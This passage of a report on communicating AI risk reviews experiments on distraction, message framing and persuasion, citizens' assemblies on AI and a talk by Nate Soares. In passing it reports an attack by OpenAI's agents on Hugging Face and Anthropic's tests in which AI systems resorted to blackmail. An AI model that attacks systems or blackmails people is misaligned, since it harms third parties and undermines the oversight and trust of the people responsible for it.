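| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested many hypotheses.

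Six of the seven changes go against the distraction claim, though only one of those six is significant. The seventh, the second study's result for impact, just misses significance. In that study, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened. The third study didn't find this, and it deserves more weight because it was larger and asked everyone to rate every statement. A rough calculation from its published figures suggests that any true fall in the impact rating was probably smaller than 0.2 points out of ten.

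In the third study, people in every group thought immediate risks were more likely than existential ones, and thought AI was more capable of causing the immediate ones. Reading five alarming headlines did not change that order.

The paper's title is stronger than its results, which Hoes and Gilardi call mixed. They report no *consistent* evidence of distraction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in saying that the distraction claim "simply is not true". It was posted on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about existential risk.

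The experiments have other limits. Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and Hoes and Gilardi balanced the samples only by gender and ideology. Participants read a few headlines once, which is very different from following the news for months. Most importantly, a rating scale lets people give every risk a high score. A voter might rate both bias and extinction at nine out of ten and still write to her representative only about extinction. The ratings in the table could not detect this kind of distraction.

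### Whether governments and campaigners get distracted

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, notes that experiments on individuals can't settle the second claim, and lists funding, expertise and the attention of regulators as open questions. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI leave documented social and environmental harms hard to see.

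Swoboda and colleagues think the evidence from politics mostly contradicts the claim that warnings about extinction distract from present harms. In 2024, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, the bill aimed at catastrophic risks. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. Swoboda and colleagues also think investment in AI grew because of ChatGPT, not warnings about extinction, and they cite a 2023 analysis which found that interest in the ethics of AI had held steady or grown. These examples show that governments kept addressing present harms, but not what governments would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

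At least one organisation, ControlAI, did change its priorities, giving up its campaign against deepfakes to concentrate on extinction risk. But it chose this focus deliberately, and its supporters may be people who would never have joined a campaign about deepfakes, so the total effort against deepfakes may have fallen very little.

Work on present harms might also reduce existential risk. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage AI does now could make other existential risks worse. For example, if deepfakes leave voters unable to agree on basic facts, a government will find it harder to act against a dangerous AI system or a pandemic. Swoboda and colleagues admit that some choices between reducing present harms and reducing existential risk remain. Removing racist material from a system's training data may make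 it fairer to job applicants, but it might do nothing to stop a more powerful system from escaping human control.

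## The case for dialogue, and how to reach community groups

How much effort should go into fairer hiring software, and how much into keeping control of more powerful systems, depends partly on what people value. MIRI, Seismic and FrameWorks disagree about what the public should hear, but each starts with a conclusion it wants people to reach. Supporters of the dialogue model want people to hear the evidence and the disagreements and then form their own judgement, even if it disappoints the meeting's organisers.

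### Why some experts began to listen

In 1985 the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, urged scientists to explain their work to the public, partly in the hope that people who understood science would support it. Later surveys found that people who know more science are, on average, only slightly more favourable to it.

A dispute over sheep did more to discredit the deficit model. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, rain washed radioactive caesium onto the hills of Cumbria in north-west England, and the government restricted the sale of sheep. Scientists expected the problem to pass within weeks because they were relying on how caesium behaves in clay. But in the hills' acid, peaty soil, the grass kept taking it up, and the last restrictions ended only in 2012. The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers and found that they had good reasons to distrust the experts.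 For example, scientists had fenced in sheep for an experiment, although farmers warned that hill sheep don't thrive in pens. More leaflets about radiation would not have helped. In 2000 a House of Lords committee called for dialogue between scientists and the public.

People who work alongside AI also know things its makers don't. A call-centre worker may know which callers the chatbot fails and what they do next. Experts have no special authority on how much risk is worth taking. If everyone agreed that a new system had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 50% chance of curing a major disease, knowledge of computer science wouldn't settle whether to build it. AI researchers also disagree widely about the risk of extinction, so a campaign that persuades the public to accept one expert's estimate may be spreading that expert's mistake.

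In *Let's give people power over AI*, Tennison and Davies argue that decisions about AI in workplaces and communities should include everyone, not just a privileged few. They work for Connected by Data, a British campaign group that has asked Parliament for a legal right of participation. Under the group's proposal, people affected by AI would have a say in how companies develop it and how governments regulate it.

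MIRI could answer that whether superintelligence would kill everyone is a question of fact, which a call-centre worker's experience doesn't help answer. That is true, but MIRI also wants countries to give up a great deal of wealth to avoid the danger, and the worker would share the cost. An assembly could hear MIRI's argument and the replies to it.

### How a citizens' assembly works

A *citizens' assembly* is a group of residents, picked partly by lot, who study an issue together and recommend what to do about it. People often call a small one a *citizens' jury*. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* divides the work into stages before, during and after the meetings. Two recent assemblies on AI show these stages in practice, one held by the Belgian government in early 2024 and the other by the AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, in November 2025.

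1. **Random selection.** The organisers write to thousands of people at random, then choose among those who say yes so that the group resembles the population. EPFL gave each volunteer a different chance of being drawn. If graduates are over-represented among the volunteers, for instance, each graduate gets a lower chance. Belgium paid participants 320 euros, arranged child care and let everyone speak their own language, since otherwise the people who come are mostly those who can afford to.
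2. **Evidence.** Participants hear from speakers and question them. The Belgians tried out 15 uses of AI on their first day, in fields from health to defence. The Swiss began with a lecture on how AI works and then questioned two members of parliament.
3. **Facilitated discussion.** Participants talk in small groups, with trained staff who stop anyone from dominating. The Swiss group did an exercise on who tends to speak and who stays quiet.
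4. **Recommendations.** The groups draft proposals, and everyone debates and votes on them. In Lausanne, staff edited the text on a large screen while participants watched.

The numbers come from *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*, which the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU published in 2024, and from *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026).

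| | Belgium | French-speaking Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| People invited | 16,200 | 7,000 |
| People willing to take part | 1,170 | 177 |
| Participants | 60 | 40 |
| Meetings | Three weekends | Two weekends |
| Result | 9 key messages | 20 proposals |

This is a much better cross-section than the audience for Soares's talk at Harvard, who had chosen to come, but it isn't a random sample of the population. About 93% of the Belgians who got a letter didn't sign up. In Switzerland, 11.2% of those who answered the organisers' questionnaire placed themselves clearly on the right, compared with 6.8% of those willing to attend. The draw raised that share only to 8.1%.

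### What the participants concluded

The Belgians said that AI should help people at work without replacing them, that a human should stay involved in its decisions, and that deepfakes are a serious danger to democracy. They worried that a few mostly foreign companies hold too much power, and they asked governments to tell the public far more about AI. They approved all nine messages almost unanimously. One man abstained because he felt he had hardly been able to join the debate, and another participant doubted that the panel knew enough about economics to include its message on the subject.

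The Swiss proposed a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit it, a label for work made by humans and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They summed up their view as "AI, good servant, bad master".

A campaigner on existential risk might find the Swiss results frustrating. In the survey before the assembly, 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, a larger share than for job losses. Yet loss of control was not one of the assembly's five main issues. The closest it came was a request in the preamble to limit how far AI systems can make decisions on their own. Perhaps participants considered the danger and decided that other things mattered more, or perhaps nobody explained it to them in any detail. The report doesn't describe the discussions fully enough to tell.

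Participants in both countries also came to like AI more. The Belgians answered the same questions before and after the panel, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their average agreement with "I trust artificial intelligence" rose from 2.6 to 3.8, while worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. Agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5, which is odd, because the panel's report lists unemployment and lost pay among the risks. The Swiss shift towards a more favourable view was statistically significant.

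This matters to anyone who expects information to cause alarm, but it doesn't show that the participants' judgement improved. Neither assembly compared its members with similar people who didn't take part. A participant could also come to trust AI more because she understood it better, because she enjoyed the demonstrations or because the speakers were cheerful about it.

A smaller Irish jury reached a firmer conclusion about regulation. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reports that a platform for patients' organisations brought 24 people together from September to December 2024 to consider AI in health care. They called for strong legislation to make sure the health service uses the technology ethically.

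None of these groups has clearly changed a law. The Belgian panel first met in February 2024, more than two months after EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The government admitted in its press release, *Citizens’ panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics*, that citizens' concerns and the Act were still some distance apart. Politicians, charities and technology companies discussed the report at a closing event in May, according to AGE Platform Europe's *AGE joined citizen debate on artificial intelligence at the BeEU final event* (2024). EPFL describes its proposals as a working basis for future debate.

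The clearest result so far is demand for more assemblies. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a national assembly on AI in June 2026. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a similar call from a one-day meeting of 99 people in Edinburgh.

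### Whoever picks the speakers can steer the result

The most serious accusation against the Belgian panel comes from Petit and Oleart (2026), who attended all three weekends. In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, they conclude that the panel served mainly to build support for policies that the EU had already adopted and that big technology companies liked. Their term "citizenwashing" means using citizens to make a decision look democratic.

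The organisers worried that participants had been too critical of AI in the early sessions, so they changed the speakers for the last one to "re-balance" the discussion. Petit and Oleart say that no speaker had fundamentally criticised AI. More than 40 experts took part, mostly from universities, consultancies and business, with no critical voices from trade unions or digital rights groups. The panel's brief was to discuss how AI should develop in Europe, which left little room to question whether it should be developed at all. When a participant raised Israel's use of AI in war, a moderator interrupted and moved on to someone else.

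The organisers had tried not to steer the citizens. They gave no opening lecture on what AI is because they thought it would impose a frame, and they let the citizens choose the themes. Petit and Oleart think the citizens instead got their idea of AI from the demonstrations and from a list of recommended books and films, which included the dystopian television series *Black Mirror* and a book by the president of Microsoft.

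If they are right, the rise in trust from 2.6 to 3.8 means little. But their account has weaknesses. They could follow only the French-speaking working groups, and they were already critical of how the EU uses such panels. They also write that calls for private investment and low taxes dominated the panel's economic proposals. Yet the panel's report describes company monopolies as a possible danger to democracy and suggests a "robot tax" to pay for training, which big technology companies would be unlikely to propose.

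The Swiss assembly had a less obvious problem. EPFL's AI centre organised it and helped pay for it, and one of the centre's professors gave the opening lecture. The assembly then recommended lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as an example of where the money could go. Participants rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and the professor may well have been fair. But people can't easily notice the absence of an argument they have never heard, so their ratings are weak evidence of balance.

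Campaigners on existential risk could steer an assembly just as easily. A panel that heard three speakers who expect extinction and then one mild sceptic would probably end up frightened. Organisers could make the process fairer by letting people who disagree each choose a speaker, publishing the list in advance and letting participants call their own witnesses. The Belgian panel drew complaints even though a committee of outside experts oversaw it and met four times, so supervision alone evidently doesn't prevent them.

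Some supporters of dialogue also stand to gain from it. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) argues that involving the public would "ease anxiety, and boost adoption" of AI. He works for IBM, though he writes in a personal capacity. An assembly that exists to make people accept AI still follows the deficit model. Consultancies also earn money from running assemblies, and Petit and Oleart say that one of them, Missions Publiques, lobbied the European Commission to hold a panel on technology and later helped to run one.

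### Too slow and too small?

AI can change a lot while an assembly is meeting. The Belgian process took three months from the first weekend to the final report, and the Swiss report came out three months after the last meeting. Five months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The Swiss participants might have chosen different priorities if they had met after the attack.

Three months is still short compared with how long governments take to make laws. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and negotiators agreed on it in December 2023, so there was time for several citizens' panels. Some conclusions also stay relevant as new models come out, such as "A person should make the final decision about a patient's treatment." The Belgian organisers asked for a broad vision partly because technical advice would soon be out of date.

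The small number of participants is a bigger problem. If each of the 60 Belgians told 50 people what they had learned, about 3,000 would hear of it, in a country of nearly 12 million. The panel was surprised by how little interest the Belgian media took. Petit and Oleart cite the philosopher Cristina Lafont, who objects that assemblies ask everyone else to defer blindly to a few people who happened to be picked. A voter who has heard none of the evidence has no particular reason to adopt the panel's conclusions.

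Organisers have tried to widen participation. A European panel of about 150 citizens, which discussed AI among other threats to democracy, ran alongside more than 500 local events, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes a trial on adult social care in the London borough of Camden. More than 1,200 residents said what mattered most to them, and 41 of them discussed the answers in depth over three online sessions. The organisers asked the wider public to comment on the ideas before the small group finished its work. A council could use the same method for a decision on AI, since nothing about it is specific to social care. But Waves, the programme that includes the trial, costs a million euros for two council areas, far more than most community groups could spend.

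### How news travels through people

In 1940 researchers from Columbia University repeatedly interviewed voters in Erie County, Ohio, during the presidential election. They had expected newspapers and radio to change people's minds directly, but voters often mentioned conversations with people they knew. The researchers suggested a *two-step flow*, in which *opinion leaders* follow the news closely and pass it on to friends, relatives and workmates. Opinion leaders are the people whom others ask, and they need not be rich or hold office.

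Trippenbach and colleagues cite this research to explain why logical arguments about extinction have not caught on, and note that later studies found similar effects in other countries and online. A union representative who reads about the Hugging Face attack may decide not to mention it, or may turn it into a story about whether managers can trust the software that sets people's shifts. Her members then hear only her version of the news, if they hear it from her at all.

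This suggests that a campaigner could achieve more by talking to ten people whom others consult than by running one large advertisement. However, many groups today have nobody the others would ask about AI, whereas voters in Ohio knew which neighbour followed politics. Opinion leaders can also spread mistakes. A well-liked parish treasurer can get the motive for the Hugging Face attack wrong, just as a newspaper column can, and people may be slower to check what he tells them.

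### Work with community groups

One of the better documented efforts took place in Greater Manchester, where researchers at Manchester Metropolitan University held three roadshows on AI with communities in Salford and Stockport, starting in July 2022. They wanted to involve people who are usually left out of debates about AI. Residents discussed how AI affects everyday life and argued over particular uses of it. Nine of them then joined a People's Panel and trained for two days, learning how a system picks up patterns from data, what bias means and how to think through a product's possible consequences. The panel later questioned researchers and companies about their plans.

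The trainers asked panel members about their motivation and confidence at the end of each day. Nine volunteers' answers can't show whether the roadshows changed what anyone else in Salford thinks. But the project gave residents a job to do, which a one-off talk rarely does.

Unions have mostly taken part through campaigns. Before the international AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Connected by Data wrote an open letter to the prime minister with the TUC (the federation of British trade unions) and the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights. Connected by Data also ran a People's Panel on AI at the time of the summit, according to its *Annual Report 2023–24*. Organisations use open letters to tell the government what they want, which is different from holding a discussion with their members.

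The assemblies also suggested where to reach people. The Belgians wanted information campaigns in places where people "feel at home and safe", such as community centres, youth clubs and retirement homes, and thought libraries had an important part to play. The Swiss suggested schools, festivals and theatre in which the audience takes part. They also wanted more money for sports clubs and scouts, though mainly to give people time away from AI. In September 2026, Citizens' Track on AI, an international campaign, was designing a toolkit for community assemblies, with workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington. The Living Library's *Global citizen deliberation on artificial intelligence* summarises an earlier proposal for many small discussions around the world.

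A parents' group or a congregation could borrow the method without the expense. The following plan for a 90-minute evening is an illustration:

- Before the meeting, the organiser asks three or four members what they have noticed AI doing, and changes the programme to fit.
- For the first 20 minutes, people talk in pairs about where they have met AI and what bothered or helped them.
- Two speakers who disagree get ten minutes each. One might think extinction is a real danger, and the other might think it distracts from what chatbots are doing to teenagers. Each says who pays them.
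- Small groups spend half an hour deciding what they would want a school, a council or a government to do, and what they still don't know.
- In the last 20 minutes, the whole group agrees on one or two requests and on who will send them. The organiser reports back when somebody replies.

The organiser could also ask everyone the same few questions before the meeting and a month later. At least one should test understanding, for example "What is one good argument against your own view?" If she measures only worry, she will be tempted to count an increase in worry as a success.

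### Who is believed

A local group will judge the speaker as well as the argument. In the Swiss survey, 734 people said how much they trusted different organisations to develop and use AI responsibly.

| Organisation | High trust | Low or no trust |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutes | 57% | 9% |
| Swiss public authorities | 42% | 16% |
| Technology companies, such as Google and OpenAI | 10% | 50% |
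| Social media companies | Under 2% | 83% |

A university ran this survey, and only about one in ten of the people it wrote to answered. People who like universities may have been more willing to reply, so 57% is probably too high, but this bias is unlikely to explain all of the wide gap between universities and companies. Rose cites an American survey with a similar ranking, in which people trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to deal with limits on AI. The Swiss results give no figure for campaigners, but 17% wanted independent bodies, such as charities and expert committees, to be mainly responsible for governing AI, compared with 6% who chose technology companies.

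These questions were about who would handle AI well, not whose warnings people believe. Listeners could reasonably take an AI company's warning as an admission against its own interest. A tobacco company that admits smoking kills is more convincing than a doctor who says so, because the admission costs it money. But they could also reasonably take the warning as a sales pitch, or as a bid for rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Low trust fits either reading, since someone who distrusts OpenAI might think the truth is even worse than the company admits.

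For this reason a speaker shouldn't rest her case on what a chief executive has said. When she describes the Hugging Face attack, she could begin with the investigators from METR and Redwood Research, and add that OpenAI gave them access and supplied the records. She should also mention her own employer and funding, because an audience may see her as someone whose salary depends on the danger being real, even though campaigners tend to think of themselves as independent.

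An early experiment suggests that trust in the messenger matters most at the start. In a study published in 1951, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss of Yale University gave students identical articles but attributed them to different sources. For example, they told some students that an article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and told others that it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Right after reading, students were much more likely to adopt an article's view if they trusted the source. Four weeks later the difference had largely disappeared, apparently because people remembered the argument better than who had made it.

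The participants were American students during the Cold War, reading about topics on which few of them had strong feelings, so the result may not carry over to AI. If it does, having a trusted local figure introduce a talk, as a teacher might with a class, would help the audience take it seriously. It would also mean that a misleading claim from a distrusted company or an unknown campaigner could later influence people who dismissed it at the time.

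## Which messages change what people think

MIRI expects a plain warning about extinction to change people's minds, while Trippenbach and colleagues expect messages about jobs and children to work better. Several experiments are relevant to this disagreement, but they measured different things. Suppose a union branch has drafted two leaflets, one about layoffs and one about extinction. It could ask members which leaflet they find more convincing, which measures *preference*. It could ask how worried they are before and after reading one, which measures *opinion change*. Asking again a month later would measure *persistence*. Members might prefer the layoffs leaflet, become more worried after reading the extinction leaflet, and have forgotten both a month later.

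Opinion change is hard to measure. If every member answers the same questions before and after reading the leaflet, some answers will change because people have had longer to think, or because they can guess what the branch hopes to hear. It is better to give the leaflet to a random half of the members and compare their answers with those of the other half. Extra time to think affects both halves equally, so it can't explain a difference between them.

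### What Americans found most compelling

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They measured preference with *maximum difference scaling*, or *MaxDiff*, a survey method in which people repeatedly pick the most and least compelling of a few messages instead of rating each one. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans online. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, so each message appeared about 3,500 times across the survey.

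Messages about jobs had the highest average score. The three messages about children came second and scored more consistently than those on any other theme. Messages about weapons did modestly well. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk came last.

Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract describes it as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". Inequality did best among those aged 25 to 34, while the weapons messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. A speaker at a university therefore shouldn't assume that the national ranking applies to her audience.

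The ranking also depends on a small number of messages. People disliked one mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," so much that it pulled the theme's average below zero. Without it, the average was zero. Existential risk also had only three messages. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that the theme matters more than the way a message presents it, and their conclusion is supported by the high scores for jobs and children under several styles of message. But three messages are too few to rule out that someone could write a better one about extinction.

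News could also change the ranking. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that worries about global security raised the scores for weapons. The attack on Hugging Face came nine months after their survey, so loss of control might score higher now.

### Why a message can come last and still work

The simplest way to score a MaxDiff survey is to count:

score = (times picked as best − times picked as worst) ÷ times shown

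In this invented example, 200 people each see the same four messages once and pick the best and the worst. Four other groups each read only one message and rate their concern about AI out of ten before and after reading it.

| Message | Picked as best | Picked as worst | Score | Concern before and after reading it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 90 | 20 | +0.35 | 5.0 to 6.5 |
| Children | 70 | 20 | +0.25 | 5.0 to 6.4 |
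| Weapons | 25 | 50 | −0.125 | 5.0 to 6.2 |
| Extinction | 15 | 110 | −0.475 | 5.0 to 6.0 |

More than half of the people pick extinction as the worst message, yet it raises concern by one point, two-thirds as much as the top-ranked message. Each person picks one best message and one worst, so the four scores add up to zero, and some message has to score below zero even if all of them work. Extinction's negative score therefore doesn't mean that it put anyone off. The scores could also be the same if none of the messages worked.

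A second problem is that people aren't very good at judging what will persuade them. In 2018 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed tests of pairs of messages and found that the message people judged more persuasive was more persuasive in only about 58% of cases, little better than a coin toss. So the extinction message could have raised concern the most and still come last.

The MaxDiff result is still useful to a campaign that can afford only one advertisement and wants people to stop and read it. It is fairly good evidence that Americans in late 2025 would rather hear about jobs than extinction, but not that warnings about extinction fail to change opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude from it that these risks "fail to mobilize concern or action".

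### From one sentence to a whole article

A single sentence about AI's benefits or dangers changes opinion very little. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021) describes an experiment in a nationally representative American survey. Some people read a sentence saying that AI could solve many of the world's problems, and others read that it could bring about the end of humanity. In the first group, 59% supported developing AI, compared with 55% of the second and 58% of people who read neither sentence. Showing some participants pictures of virtual assistants, household robots or menacing machines from films also made no difference. Using a picture of the Terminator in a talk may therefore do less harm than critics fear, but it probably won't help much either.

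A longer text had a larger effect in a May 2024 experiment, published in *Science Communication* in 2025. The researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans. One group read a mock news article of about 400 words on how AI would improve jobs, health care, public safety and education. Another read an article of similar length about harm in the same areas, such as pupils who might never learn to write properly. A control group read only a short definition of AI, which the other groups also saw. The table shows how far each article moved the average answer, compared with the control group, on scales from 1 to 7.

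| Belief | Article on benefits | Article on risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI will improve jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| The federal government should regulate AI | No significant change | +0.21 |
| Scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI | No significant change | +0.31 |
| Science solves problems rather than creating new ones | No significant change | −0.22 |

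Bad news changed people's views two to three times as much as good news did. An article about the dangers of AI also lowered people's trust in science in general (last row), so a campaign that frightens its audience may reduce their trust in the scientists it relies on for support.

The figures may be a little too high. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read, so this rule removed nobody from it. The people left in the two reading groups may therefore have been more attentive, and perhaps easier to persuade, than the control group. The article on risks also combined so many harms that the results can't show which of them mattered, or whether a speaker should start with layoffs or with surveillance.

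People outside an experiment also hear opposing arguments. If the effects of the two articles added together, someone who read both would score 0.40 points lower on the first question, half the drop from reading about the risks alone. Nobody in the experiment read both, so this is only a guess.

Positive messages about AI may also weaken support for regulation, although they didn't in the 2024 experiment. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested messages about whether AI helps or harms the environment on a representative sample of 2,142 people in the United States. People who read the positive message became more optimistic about AI's environmental effects, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of government subsidies for AI. The results may differ because a specific promise is more convincing than a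 general one. Campaigners who want new laws should expect the industry's own messages to have some effect.

### Human-like wording and a packet of warnings

FrameWorks tells speakers not to describe AI in human terms. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such descriptions change people's opinions. Between January and May 2026, the researchers recruited Americans with no background in computer science to read seven or eight pages of articles and answer questions before and after. Of these participants, 815 passed a short test of whether they had understood the articles.

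Most participants read neutral articles about either large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or recommendation systems (software that suggests films and products). Hou and colleagues wrote two versions of each set. They wrote in one that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The facts were otherwise the same.

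The wording made little difference. Hou and colleagues compared the two versions on 13 outcomes, including who is to blame when AI does harm, whether AI will replace doctors and teachers, and whether people might lose control of it. They measured the strength of the evidence with a *Bayes factor*. A factor of 8 in favour of "no effect" means the results were eight times as likely if the wording didn't matter as if it did. They treated anything under 3 as inconclusive. With both technologies combined, 12 of the 13 outcomes favoured no effect and the other was inconclusive. On the three questions with five-point scales, the effects of the two versions never differed by more than about 0.12 points.

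This is better evidence than an ordinary failure to find an effect, because a Bayes factor can distinguish "probably no effect" from "not enough data". But it covers only one sitting with neutral articles. Years of headlines about what AI "wants", or human-like wording in an account of an attack, could have a larger effect. A speaker who slips and says that a chatbot "thinks" probably won't change many opinions that evening, but accuracy is still a reason to choose words carefully.

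A fifth group read a packet of warnings containing extracts from a paper on catastrophic risks by the Center for AI Safety, a *New York Times* article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's report on tests in which AI systems resorted to blackmail. Ninety-seven people read the packet and passed the test. The table's final column is a rough average of the changes Hou and colleagues report for the other four groups.

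| Five-point scale | Before the warnings | After | Change | Change in the other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society | 2.25 | 1.85 | −0.40 | +0.10 |
| Testing can make AI safe | 2.17 | 1.85 | −0.32 | +0.18 |
| People may lose control of AI | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.14 | −0.55 |

The first change is very unlikely to be due to chance, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a real shift. The Bayes factor for the second is 37. Readers of the warnings hardly changed their views on whether AI will replace human workers or on how far users and developers are to blame for harm.

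In the third row, people who had just read about catastrophe appear to have become slightly less worried about losing control because the statements they were asked about changed. Before reading, they considered fairly mild statements, such as that humans may rely on AI too much. Afterwards they considered stronger ones, including that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. Fewer people accept the stronger statements, so agreement fell in every group, but it fell least among those who had read the warnings.

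Hou and colleagues looked only at the change within the warnings group, which they class as inconclusive. The fairest comparison is with the people who read about language models, whose agreement fell by 0.29 or 0.41 depending on the wording. Against that baseline, the warnings may have raised concern about losing control by roughly 0.2 points. The safety testing questions also changed between the two surveys, and the other groups gave more trusting answers the second time, so the drop of 0.32 in that row probably understates the warnings' effect.

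The packet's effect on trust in testing could be good or bad. The Hugging Face attack gave people good reason to doubt these tests, but a reader who concludes that testing is useless might stop supporting laws that require it.

### A talk to people who chose to come

On 11 March 2026 Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He gave a 13-minute talk and then spoke for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a physics lecturer who raised objections. Kestin asked, for example, whether language models might understand human values fairly well because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

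About 180 people came, and Kestin and Soares matched the answers of 89 who filled in a survey both before and after. They asked respondents for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies carry on largely unimpeded. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people didn't change their answer, but 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change in percentage points |
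|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, in their own view | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One further person had heard nothing at all. Newcomers changed their estimates most, as we would expect if the arguments were new to them. All the groups had started with similar estimates, so by the end of the evening the people who knew least tended to give higher estimates than those who knew most. The newcomers may have recognised a danger that others underrate, or they may have given too much weight to the first good speaker they heard. Only two of the ten experts changed their answers, which is too few to show that expertise makes people more sceptical.

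Newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take the link between higher estimates and higher confidence as a sign that people had properly updated their beliefs. But AI researchers disagree widely about this probability, and an hour-long event can't have resolved that. Someone who leaves surer of a number may understand the subject less well than someone who leaves with more doubts.

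The survey form exaggerated some of the changes in people's estimates. People chose between ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the middle of its range. They would therefore count a rise from 59% to 61% as a rise from 50% to 70%.

The evidence has more serious problems. One of the paper's two authors gave the talk. The study had no control group, and people who had just heard a speaker argue that AI will kill everyone may have felt they ought to give a higher figure, although the survey was anonymous. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left early because they weren't convinced, the average rise is too high.

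The audience was also very unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction. When Harvard's student association put the same sentence to 273 undergraduates in 2024, about 40% agreed. The result is a reasonable guide to how a talk on AI risk affects interested people who choose to attend, but a much weaker guide to how it would affect students at a school assembly, who didn't choose to come.

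### Two earlier and smaller studies

The Existential Risk Observatory tested existing news articles and videos on 500 American and Dutch adults in 2023. Each group of 50 read or watched one item. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had more effect than articles.

The Observatory also asked people to list the events most likely to cause human extinction. It counted an item as effective for anyone who placed AI higher on the list after seeing it, or who mentioned AI for the first time. On average, 40% of people met this test, from 26% for the weakest item to 64% for the strongest. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because anyone who has just watched a video about AI is likely to think of AI when asked for a list. The count also ignores people who moved AI down the list, so someone who answered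 carelessly and happened to put AI higher the second time would count as a success.

Wilson compared four short texts about AI risk. One listed experts' worries, and another explained that AI can take its goals too literally. A third compared humanity to an eight-year-old who has to hire someone to run a huge company. The last was a story about people gradually losing control as businesses and governments hand over more decisions. He tested the texts on 20 friends and relatives and then on 80 paid participants from the survey website Prolific, with 25 readers for each text. After about three minutes, 79% said their text had made them more concerned, and 81% said it had made them more supportive of regulation.

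Wilson didn't measure readers' concern before they read the text. He asked them afterward whether it had changed, and people often can't tell, as FrameWorks' pilot survey suggested. His answer choices were also lopsided, with three levels of "more concerned" (slightly, moderately and much) but only one of "less concerned". Survey takers often assume that the middle option is the normal answer, and here it was "slightly more concerned".

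The story about gradual loss of control did best. Wilson scored the answers from −1 (less concerned) to 3 (much more concerned), and the story averaged 1.88, compared with 1.24 for the text about literal goals. He acknowledges that the differences between the four texts could be chance. A standard rule of thumb shows why. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two messages, a researcher needs about this many people for each one:

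n = 16 × (s ÷ d)²

Here *d* is the difference in average scores, and *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. In Wilson's study *s* was about 1.06 and the largest difference was 0.64, so he needed around 44 readers per text and had 25. He would have needed even more to account for choosing the largest of several differences. The story also took readers over four minutes, while the experts' views took about a minute and a half, so readers may have responded to the story's length.

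### How long the change lasts

In each of these experiments, the researchers asked their final questions in the same session as the reading or the talk. None of the studies reports a later follow-up with the same people. The Observatory says it did not investigate how long its effects lasted, and cites earlier research in which about half of such an effect persisted.

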